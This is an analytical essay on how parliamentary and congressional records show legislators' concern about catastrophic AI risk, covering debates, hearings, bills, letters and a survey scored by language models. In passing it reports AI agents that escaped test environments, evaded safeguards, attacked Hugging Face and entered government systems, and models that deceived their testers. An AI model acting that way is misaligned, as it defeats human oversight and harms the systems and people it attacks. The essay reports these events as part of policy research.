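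Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that such events, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this a "blind spot." It asked the new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to work out what those signs would be, and it wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models.

The witnesses cited here agreed that the AI models of 2023 could not end humanity, but they disagreed about the existential risk from later systems. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that the abilities of current systems were "meaningfully different" from those an existential disaster would require. Stuart Russell, who had warned the US Senate about loss of control in July 2023, thought that language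 models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but called them "a piece of the puzzle." He said they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, and he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to add it.

In its summary, the committee went further than this evidence, calling concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and a possible distraction from more immediate priorities. The testimony supports the forecast for the next three years fairly well. It gives much less support to "exaggerated," because people who worry about extinction mostly worry about systems that do not exist yet. The committee was more cautious in its chapter on risk, where it conceded that experts still debated the timing and said that the government had a duty to monitor every possibility.

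This document has 13 numbered paragraphs on catastrophic risk and seven on existential risk. But the committee said overall that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to opportunities. A researcher who counted passages without coding for stance would record the committee as alarmed by extinction risk, when it was asking for less attention to it.

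### The Commons science committee

The House of Commons science committee was investigating how to govern AI at about the same time. Its interim report of August 2023 listed twelve challenges, including privacy, copyright and employment. Bias came first and existential risk last, though the order is weak evidence of priority. The committee noted that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life and said that, if this was possible, governments needed to protect national security.

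The committee published its final report in May 2024. According to a press release reposted by Wired-Gov, it wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused to let officials test their models before release, which companies had agreed to allow at Bletchley Park. It also called £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient." Testing before release is one of the main defenses against dangerous models, but neither point would count as concern about catastrophe under a rule that requires a speaker to name a harm.

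The committee's successor questioned the technology secretary in early December 2025, and MPs (members of the Commons) afterwards focused on whether there would be a law. A few days later, two of them described her answer differently. Chi Onwurah, the committee's Labour chair, said the secretary had promised legislation wherever it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said she had suggested there would be no general AI law before the next election. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, so much of the later British argument about AI safety is about that promise, and a member can press a minister on it without mentioning any danger.

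### The human rights committee

On December 17, 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, questioned two American professors. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville studies AI safety and thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school studies how AI changes work and education.

*Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, shows that the chair, Lord Alton, brought up catastrophe before either witness had spoken. He asked whether people should look ahead with "apocalyptic apprehension." He mentioned AI that could design new pathogens, quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI would redesign itself until humans "would be superseded," and then asked what this meant for the human race. Alton was clearly the first to raise loss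 of control and biological weapons. He was probably the first to raise extinction too, although "superseded" could mean something short of death. Yampolskiy, one of the witnesses, was the first to use the phrase "existential risks," in answer to a question about his career.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called life the most fundamental human right and asked the witnesses how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven." Mollick put himself at four or five, but urged the committee to listen to "the 11s" as well.

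Mollick's answer is hard to code. He was skeptical that superintelligence was coming and kept returning to jobs and schools, but he put his worry about the destruction of the world at four or five out of ten, which is high. His answer should count as concern, with a note that he thought the subject should not distract from more immediate problems.

Two of the six members present (33 percent), Alton and Swayne, raised a catastrophe themselves. A third, Lord Murray, asked how to stop superintelligence after Yampolskiy had called it a replacement for humanity. Counting him would raise the share to 50 percent. The other questions were whether technology companies could regulate themselves, whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and what the committee should recommend. Yampolskiy wanted a ban on uncontrolled superintelligence. Mollick suggested a body that could react quickly to new developments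 and public investment in a few useful areas such as tutoring.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published nine months later, focuses on other issues. Its chapter on human rights has headings for discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and puts everything else under "Other rights." Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the main recommendation was a new oversight body with real powers and rules for the whole AI supply chain. Such a body could also act on catastrophic risk. A researcher who coded only the report's headings would therefore find a focus on bias and privacy, even though catastrophe dominated the December session.

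Other sessions of the same inquiry also sounded different. The chair opened a later session on the government's approach by asking whether ministers were putting innovation ahead of human rights, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

### From the workforce to whistleblowers

The Commons Business and Trade Committee turned to a new subject in April 2026, when it began an inquiry into AI and jobs. The chair of the first panel opened with the race to build the most advanced systems, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), but the announced subject was business and the workforce. The inquiry reached question 237 in July, when the committee questioned three ministers in its final panel.

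On October 13 the committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened another inquiry, this time into AI safety and governance as well as adoption. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with government officials and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that members had heard "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead," according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

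That order of witnesses is a good way to test a warning, because the companies had to answer it the same day. Senators could not get a same-day answer from OpenAI two weeks earlier, because Sam Altman had declined to testify.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two British inquiries, so the attack is an obvious explanation for the new subject. But the committee also gained responsibility for science and innovation over the summer, so it might have taken up AI safety anyway.

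On November 18, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law. Among other things, the law lacks controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, compulsory incident reporting, and a "power to stop." The summary mentions AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. The committee argues for closing the gaps partly on economic grounds, saying that Britain will not adopt AI widely unless people trust it. Coders would therefore need to apply both a loss of control code and an innovation code to much of the report.

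### Debates without witnesses

Parliamentary debates have no witnesses, so everything in the transcript comes from legislators. This makes debates better than committee sessions as a record of what members choose to say. Debates are also easier to arrange, because a single backbencher can obtain one on extinction without persuading a committee chair. One member can therefore have a large effect on how often the subject comes up.

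Four sessions in December 2025 and January 2026 dealt with AI safety or superintelligence. The table counts members, excluding ministers and those who only interrupted another speech or spoke about procedure. The last column adds borderline cases, such as a speaker who feared technology "controlling us" without explaining how.

| Session | Subject | Clearly raised catastrophe | With borderline cases |
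|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, December 10 | AI safety | 2 of 15 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Lords, January 8 | Keeping advanced AI safe and controllable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Lords, January 26 | Superintelligence (short questions) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Lords, January 29 | A moratorium on superintelligence | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

In the three full debates, the share rose as the subject became narrower. Peers who asked to speak about a moratorium on superintelligence were likely to mention the harm the technology might do, so the rise is not evidence that members became more worried over the seven weeks.

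The December debate took place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened it by defining AI safety as the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, he divided his speech into the good, the bad and "the potential end of the world." He quoted several leading scientists on losing control of AI and described models that had deceived their testers.

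Most of the other speakers then discussed subjects other than catastrophe. Sarah Russell talked about sexist images and pay advice, Jim Shannon about scams, and Chris Evans about novelists whose work AI companies had used without permission. Several were alarmed by chatbots that gave children dangerous advice. Mark Sewards described an AI version of himself that he had built for his constituents and then shut down because it made more work than it saved. Only Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist, clearly returned to catastrophe, saying he wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that people could control it.

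Spencer answered that argument for the Conservatives. He acknowledged that others had spoken of existential risk, but thought it naive to expect hostile states to obey an international agreement. Because he disputed only the remedy, the passage counts as a mention of extinction with no clear stance on whether the risk is real.

The January 8 debate took place in the Lords' Grand Committee, which holds debates and hears no witnesses, so a program that searched headings for "committee" would misfile it as oral evidence. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, had asked about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI might one day escape human control. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and asked the government to recognize it publicly as an extinction threat.

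Some peers took up the question but described different dangers. Baroness Kidron said that long before any dramatic accident, Britain could become so dependent on American technology companies that it could no longer act as a sovereign state. Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and spoke about power cuts and severed undersea cables. Both were, in a sense, describing a loss of control over national infrastructure rather than over an AI system with its own goals.

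Baroness Harding had sat on the Lords committee that called existential risk exaggerated in 2024, but she later said in a speech that there were "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control. She suggested a commission like the one led by the philosopher Mary Warnock in the 1980s, which proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. A committee report is a joint text, so Harding may never have fully agreed with the word "exaggerated." Her speech is a reason not to treat a committee's conclusion as the settled view of each member.

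Harding repeated the suggestion on January 26, when Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government about superintelligence. Hunt quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that a worst case could bring "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control." The other five questioners, who each had time for only one short question, asked about a delayed consultation, the Warnock idea, jobs, diplomacy and the strength of existing regulators.

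Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) prints each speaker's name one speech too late in its copy of this exchange. Hunt's warning appears under the minister's title and the minister's reassuring answer under Hunt's name, which would badly distort a count by speaker.

### The argument over a moratorium

Hunt's debate three days later had the highest share of speakers who mentioned catastrophe. Five of the ten broadly supported an international halt or prohibition, and the other five opposed one or doubted that it was practical (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

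Hunt based his case on precedent. Nuclear powers had agreed to disarmament during the Cold War, and nearly every country had accepted the ban on chemical weapons. Neither agreement was perfect, but he thought both had made the world safer. He also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that nuclear weapons were a poor comparison because building them takes huge facilities that other countries can see, and North Korea still managed it. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide and would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage, so he worried more about the West halting alone than about the West developing it. This is a serious objection to a halt by one country, but a weaker one to the agreement between countries that Hunt proposed.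 It also depends on the training of the most advanced models being easy to conceal, when that training currently requires very large numbers of scarce chips. Lord Goldsmith had made that point on January 8, when he suggested monitoring the chips and the data centers that hold them.

Others doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, called it unenforceable. He wanted a government consultation on the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing.

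Markham and Hunt both described superintelligence as a grave danger, but only one of them supported a ban, so whether they are counted together depends on whether the count measures concern or support for a ban. A word search for "catastrophic" would also find the Bishop of Hereford, who used it about unemployment, although he spoke separately about machines that people could not safely shut down.

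### What ministers said in reply

Ministers gave much the same answer each time. They said regulators should control most AI "at the point of use," with, for example, the medical regulator handling AI in medicine and the financial regulator handling AI in banking. They also said the AI Security Institute would study the most advanced models and had tested more than 30.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, compared this approach to regulating the car instead of the wheel. A good argument for it is that the same model can write a poem or a fraudulent email, and a specialist regulator is more likely to know which uses do harm in its own field.

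Lord Clement-Jones, another Liberal Democrat, objected that this fails for superintelligence, because nobody can regulate how people use a system that has escaped their control. The attack on Hugging Face later in 2026 strengthened his objection. The agents responsible were still in testing at OpenAI, so there was no customer or sector for a regulator to supervise. The November committee report identified the same weakness when it called for controls on training and internal use.

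The replies also tended to move away from catastrophe, as in two exchanges recorded by Westminster Brief. In February 2026, a peer asked about superintelligence, and the minister mentioned serious risks before turning to economic growth and the 38 of 50 commitments the government had met in its plan for AI. In May, an MP asked about existential risks on a par with nuclear weapons, and the minister cited existing regulations and new powers over chatbots. A coder who classified each exchange as a whole could put the first under innovation and the second under child safety.

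Ministers did not deny the danger, however. In March, a minister responded to a written question about how the technology department defined loss of control by saying that many experts took the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Leong said in the January 8 debate that safety was about keeping human control over advances in AI. Fairfax had asked for an endorsement of the claim that everyone's life is at risk, but the coding scheme counts such answers only as reporting or acknowledging a risk.

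### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence because of what it calls the extinction risk.

The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK, punishable by large fines or prison. It would also restrict work that could lead to superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the human authorities responsible for stopping it, regardless of how it scores against humans on intellectual tasks.

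Sobel told the Commons that nobody knew how to keep superintelligence under human control. He described it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres," able to seize essential infrastructure. Although this passage is about loss of control, a search for ControlAI's usual term, "extinction," would miss it, because Sobel spoke of sovereignty and security and did not use that word in the part the law firm quoted.

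The bill will almost certainly fail, because it is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without government support, and very few of those become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel wrote in an article that over 125 parliamentarians had joined a coalition that supports binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, and signing a statement takes less commitment than making a speech.

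Sobel and ControlAI had worked together before the bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal, supported by more than ten MPs, to let ministers order the shutdown of data centers in an emergency.

### Speeches written with outside help

The members who opened the three full debates each thanked a campaign group. In December, Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and recommended the group's briefing to other MPs. Fairfax said ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech, and Hunt also thanked it for its support. Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's advisers in the first Lords debate, as did Baroness Foster in the second.

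This matters for a count because speeches that draw on the same briefing are not independent signs of concern. In the three debates, 16 of 37 speeches (43 percent) clearly raised catastrophe. Removing the five whose speakers thanked a group for help lowers that to 11 of 32 (34 percent), so the help accounts for a modest part of the share.

It may account for much more of the total. None of the 37 speeches would have been given if Mohamed, Fairfax and Hunt had not obtained these debates, and the transcripts don't show whether they would have done so on their own. Fairfax probably would have. He told peers that he had first spoken about AI in the Lords in his twenties, after reading a book on the subject, and had returned to it two years before this debate.

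Speakers' thanks are also an incomplete record of who briefed them. On January 8, Goldsmith warned against "scrambling for retroactive solutions" without crediting any group. Three weeks later, Foster warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes" in a speech that did credit a group. They may have read the same briefing, but Foster had been at the earlier debate and could have picked up the phrase from Goldsmith.

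Outside groups also brief members on subjects other than catastrophe, and these debates have many examples. Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which wanted a definition of risk that included money, reputation and mental health. Emily Darlington relied on research by the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity for young people, when she spoke about chatbots. Lord Stevenson thanked a research center at Glasgow University for recent discussions. For the January 8 debate, members could also read a neutral briefing from the House of Lords Library that mentioned data privacy, biases and misinformation near the start.

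This reply is a good reason to keep the speeches. Removing ControlAI's contribution but keeping the Molly Rose Foundation's would make catastrophe look rarer relative to chatbots than it was. Members also choose which briefings to use and are responsible for what they say.

The reply is less convincing for changes over time. If a group hires more staff and contacts more members than it did the year before, speeches on its subject will probably increase. A chart will then show growing attention in Parliament, but not that the increase came from one campaign. Researchers could record every speech that acknowledges a briefing, on any subject, and publish the totals with and without those speeches. Records of American hearings need the same information, although members of Congress rarely say who helped with their questions.

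### A different timeline from Washington

US and UK committees diverged on catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024. Senators heard long warnings about extinction in July 2023 and September 2024. In Britain, the government did the most to promote the subject, by hosting the Bletchley Park summit and setting up an institute to test advanced models. The Lords committee responded that ministers were giving it too much weight.

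Britain's run of debates on superintelligence came in the winter of 2025–26, about half a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain it. The MI5 warning is a likelier cause, since Fairfax built his question around it and Hunt also quoted it. Another is Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model, since speakers cited the disclosure in all three full debates. A third is the campaign groups' work with members. These all happened at about the same time, so their effects cannot be separated using the transcripts.

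Comparing the winter debates with American hearings also makes Britain look further ahead of the United States than it was. The fair comparison is with speeches on the floor of the House and Senate. In committee sessions, the House China committee discussed losing control of AI in June 2025, six months before Alton questioned Yampolskiy and Mollick.

After July 2026, the timelines in Parliament and Congress nearly matched. Sobel introduced his bill in the same month that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced one in Congress to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats both efforts as responses to the same fear of AI systems escaping human control. The Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing and the Commons session with former AI company staff were 13 days apart.

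The Commons committee agreed its report four weeks after that session. The government usually replies within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. Ministers will then have to respond in writing to the proposed power to stop dangerous AI. Neither a Lords debate nor a Senate hearing requires such a response.

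## Does talk in a hearing show that legislators are concerned?

Mentions of extinction in hearings can overstate or understate how much legislators worry about it. To find out how well hearings reflect concern, researchers need another record of what individual members think. The most complete one for Congress is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey that an author writing as zroe1 published online in January 2026.

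### A survey scored by language models

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a danger to humanity, and how far rivalry with China drove their views. On the China scale, a member who never mentioned China got 0, one who cited it among other motives got 50, and one who cited only China got 100. The author plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Running the code costs about $300.

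Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members of Congress, or 28 percent of the 535 seats. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and they showed no obvious split by party. Most of the members who scored highest for worry about extinction were Democrats, though the author thought the overall plot looked "mostly like noise." Many members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China.

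The author names 21 members who take AGI seriously and describes each one's attitude to safety. Sorting those descriptions by party shows that both parties can take AGI seriously without both being worried about it.

| Author's description | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about safety | 9 | 2 |
| Somewhat or perhaps concerned | 1 | 2 |
| Mainly focused on the race with China | 1 | 6 |
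| Total | 11 | 10 |

The two Republicans in the top row are Josh Hawley and Nathaniel Moran. Both have sponsored bills that deal with AI escaping human control.

The author admits that summarizing beliefs is subjective, that politicians often change their positions, and that scores from a language model are noisy. An AI system also wrote much of the code. The author checked every quotation in the article and some of the others, and found at least one small mistake, but had no second scorer to test how reliable the ratings were. Some of the evidence is thin. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is on the list because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. In his quotation, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, calls AI a very consequential technology but doesn't mention AGI.

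The survey also covers public statements of every kind, so its percentages can't replace a count of hearings. The two aren't fully independent either, because the survey's quotations for Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda both come from the China committee's hearing of June 2025. The author notes that Tokuda's rating rests on very little else. If a count of hearings and the survey both identify Tokuda as concerned, both rely mostly on the same evidence.

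A journalist who built a similar database found a stronger partisan divide. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly preferring a hands-off approach. The two results are compatible, because members can agree that AGI is coming and still disagree about whether the government should regulate it. A researcher who measures concern by support for regulation will find a wider party gap than one who measures it by belief in the danger.

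### Chairs choose the subject

A count of hearings partly measures what committee chairs care about. Richard Blumenthal had fewer chances to speak about catastrophe after he lost a subcommittee chairmanship in January 2025, but there is no sign that he became less concerned. A year later the survey still rated him as concerned, and in September 2026 he wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI agents that had evaded safeguards.

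Members sometimes ask about something other than the chair's subject. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the June 2025 session was "supposed to be a routine House hearing about US-China competition," yet members of both parties asked about losing control of AI. They could have asked only about China, so their questions are better evidence of concern than the same questions would be at a hearing on rogue AI.

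The best check would be whether legislators raise catastrophe in hearings where neither the title nor any witness's written testimony mentions it, since they would then be doing so unprompted. Tokuda's question was prompted, because it began with what the witness Mark Beall had just told the committee. Prompted mentions are still some evidence of concern, since most of the other members heard the same testimony and asked about something else.

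### Members who raise a risk to dismiss it

A member may bring up a danger to argue against it. Senator Tim Sheehy's 2025 joke about Skynet comes close, and there are clearer cases outside hearings. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A word search would count this as a leading Republican talking about extinction, even though he was playing down the risk.

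Recording each speaker's stance solves most of this problem. Few members flatly dismissed catastrophic risk at the best-known hearings since 2023, so excluding dismissals would probably lower the totals only a little.

Half-persuaded members are harder to classify. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that "maybe we should be scared" of the most advanced models, but said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licensing such models "the wrong path." Both remarks appear in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, which also describes the industry's contacts with Obernolte. In 2026 both men sponsored bills on the most advanced AI. They may have become more worried, or they may have been worried all along and changed their minds only about legislation.

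A researcher could follow the same members over several years and record their view of the danger separately from their view of the remedy. Lieu's 2024 remark would then count as mild concern combined with doubt about a law.

### A few members with a lot to say

Mentions can also come mostly from a few legislators who raise the subject often. Common Dreams described Sanders as "one of the few members of Congress to consistently sound the alarm" about AI. If Sanders spoke about extinction at ten hearings and nobody else mentioned it, a chart counting passages would look much the same as if ten senators had each spoken about it once.

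At least seven different members of Congress clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe at five well-known hearings (four in 2023 and the China committee's in June 2025): Blumenthal, John Kennedy, Rich McCormick, Maggie Hassan, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Tokuda. Seven is about 1 percent of Congress, though most members had no chance to speak at any of the five.

The survey's list of 21 members includes only four of the seven. It omits Kennedy, McCormick and Hassan, although in 2023 Kennedy had raised the possibility of AI killing everyone. In September 2026 he was preparing a bill to require an AI kill switch, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). In this case the hearing was a better guide to his later behavior than a web search covering all his public statements.

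A small group can still matter if its members act. Blumenthal, Kennedy and Moran put their names to bills on AI safety, and Krishnamoorthi and Hassan signed letters about dangerous AI capabilities. That means at least five of the seven (71 percent) acted outside the hearings. Interpreting that figure would also require knowing how many members who attended the same hearings but never mentioned catastrophe did the same, as a share of that group.

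### Silence and committee assignments

Members question witnesses mainly in their own committees, so a member who works on farming or veterans' affairs may rarely attend a hearing where loss of control is relevant. Senator Adam Schiff, who is not among the 21 members named in the survey, wrote in September 2026 that he had been "hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years" from companies and workers in California (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He wrote this after the danger had become front-page news, when a senator had good reason to claim early knowledge of it. But his account is plausible, and he has since introduced one of the strictest AI bills in Congress.

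Schiff also doubted that all his colleagues had been learning about the subject, so committee assignments don't explain every member's silence. Researchers can account for those assignments by calculating percentages only from members who spoke at an AI hearing, or by looking at letters and public statements, which members of any committee can make.

Future changes to committees could easily distort a count of how often catastrophe is mentioned. House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Lieu, both of whom the survey rated as concerned, want a select committee on AI with subpoena power. LaCasse (2026) writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist. A select committee would give the most worried members a regular place to speak, and mentions of catastrophe could rise sharply even if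 nobody in Congress had become more worried.

### What members put in letters

On May 13, 2026, 35 House members (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats) wrote to the national cyber director about AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched.

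The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), is mostly about fixing software. The members wanted a plan for handling a flood of reports about software flaws, and they wanted trusted defenders to have early access to powerful models. They also asked the government to watch for sudden jumps in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and do AI research, including building its own successors. They requested a briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

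Only five of the 35 signers are among the 21 members the survey named: Don Beyer, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu and Moran. The survey had described eight of its 14 House members as concerned about safety. Five of those eight signed the letter, and none of the other six did. This is modest evidence that the ratings measured something real. Party alone can't explain the difference, since more than half of the signers were Republicans.

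The other 30 signatures suggest that worry about dangerous AI capabilities had spread well beyond the survey's list. The signers include John Moolenaar, who at a June 2025 hearing had spoken of AI as a new Cold War with China, and Ro Khanna, who had asked there about outside testing without naming a catastrophe. But signing a letter takes little effort, and this one describes no disaster on a national scale. The signers asked for preparation "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance," so a member could sign without believing in AGI. The letter is a borderline case under the rule that a speaker must name a catastrophic harm.

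Senators' letters also add to what they said at hearings. In June 2026 Ted Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that a federal testing center could no longer publish its findings on the most advanced models (Office of Sen. Budd (2026)). Budd doesn't warn of catastrophe in the letter, but he shows an interest in safety testing that he barely hinted at in his opening speech at the September 2025 hearing with Kratsios.

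In December 2025 Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, joined Hassan in writing to the cyber director about the Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic's Claude had carried out almost without human help (Hassan and Ernst (2025)). Ten months later, at the "Rogue AI" hearing, Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did. She evidently took AI-run attacks seriously and still opposed slowing down, so counting opposition to a pause as lack of concern would misclassify her.

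### The alarm of September 2026

The reaction in Congress to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a broader sign of concern. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, wrote that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Rozen reported for Reuters on September 10 that the response was wider than after earlier warnings from company staff, and included lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully in debates over AI rules.

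Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Rozen named eight members, including four the survey had not listed: Ted Cruz, Anna Paulina Luna, Patty Murray and Mark Kelly. Cruz spoke on a television talk show about legislation for AI's "catastrophic risks." He had chaired the May 2025 Commerce Committee hearing where such risks hardly came up.

These statements are evidence that concern had spread, but they all came within days of one another, in response to the same news. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that lawmakers were "jolted awake." A member who posts once during a week of alarming headlines may be less worried than one who has asked about the danger for years.

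Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15. A private lunch is a useful test of priorities because senators don't need to sound alarmed for a public audience. But this was only one lunch, and some of the senators present may already have made up their minds.

### What bills reveal

Writing a bill takes more work than making a statement, and by December Congress had several bills on the most advanced AI. The table gives the status of five prominent proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the first three on December 4.

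| Proposal | Main backers | Central idea | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Without its original Republican co-leader |
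| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; temporary pause on advanced AI | Introduced in September |
| Senate AI safety bill | Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar, John Thune | Rules for AI's risks, still under negotiation | Talks at a standstill on September 29 |

AI bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse with this Congress and have to be reintroduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement on his own bill. This lack of progress is weak evidence that legislators are indifferent, because President Trump opposed new restrictions and the parties disagreed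 about whether a federal law should override state ones.

Hashim and colleagues welcomed the first three bills as proof that politicians had moved from vague statements to concrete text. But a bill's text is an imperfect guide to its sponsors' fears. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American proposals, including state laws, and found that all of them covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that most also covered loss of control. When nearly every bill has the same list, a sponsor may have copied it from an earlier one.

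Sponsors' stated reasons are more revealing. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs spoke of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer cited "the growing chorus of warnings from experts." Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, wanted companies to show "they've done their homework" and named no harm. A researcher coding Maloy's statement would record no concern about catastrophe, although she supports the strictest of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared.

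Members can also back a safety bill for business reasons. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Representative Scott Peters praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Trahan's motive was closer to fear of catastrophe. She had decided to support an earlier draft bill with Obernolte because of Mythos's hacking abilities, according to LawAI.

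Sanders and Casar were the most explicit. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they cited the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test and warned that AI could help create biological weapons that kill tens of millions of people. They proposed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who breaks the ban. Khanna planned a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, and spoke of "civilizational extinction risk" (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Fifteen months earlier, at the China committee's hearing, he had described no such danger. The transcript alone can't show whether he did not yet fear extinction or used his five minutes for something else.

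### Too little concern in the record, or too much?

Hearings may understate legislators' concern because few of them are about catastrophe. Only two of 31 hearings on a list of AI sessions from 2025 and 2026 had titles that clearly indicated that subject, so worried members had few natural occasions to speak. Some discussion also took place in private. Besides the AI Insight Forums, the Senate held three closed AI briefings for all senators in 2023 and 2024, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Sanders's briefing with Geoffrey Hinton in September 2026 was also private. Hearing transcripts include none of these discussions, nor the views of most of the 35 members who signed the May letter.

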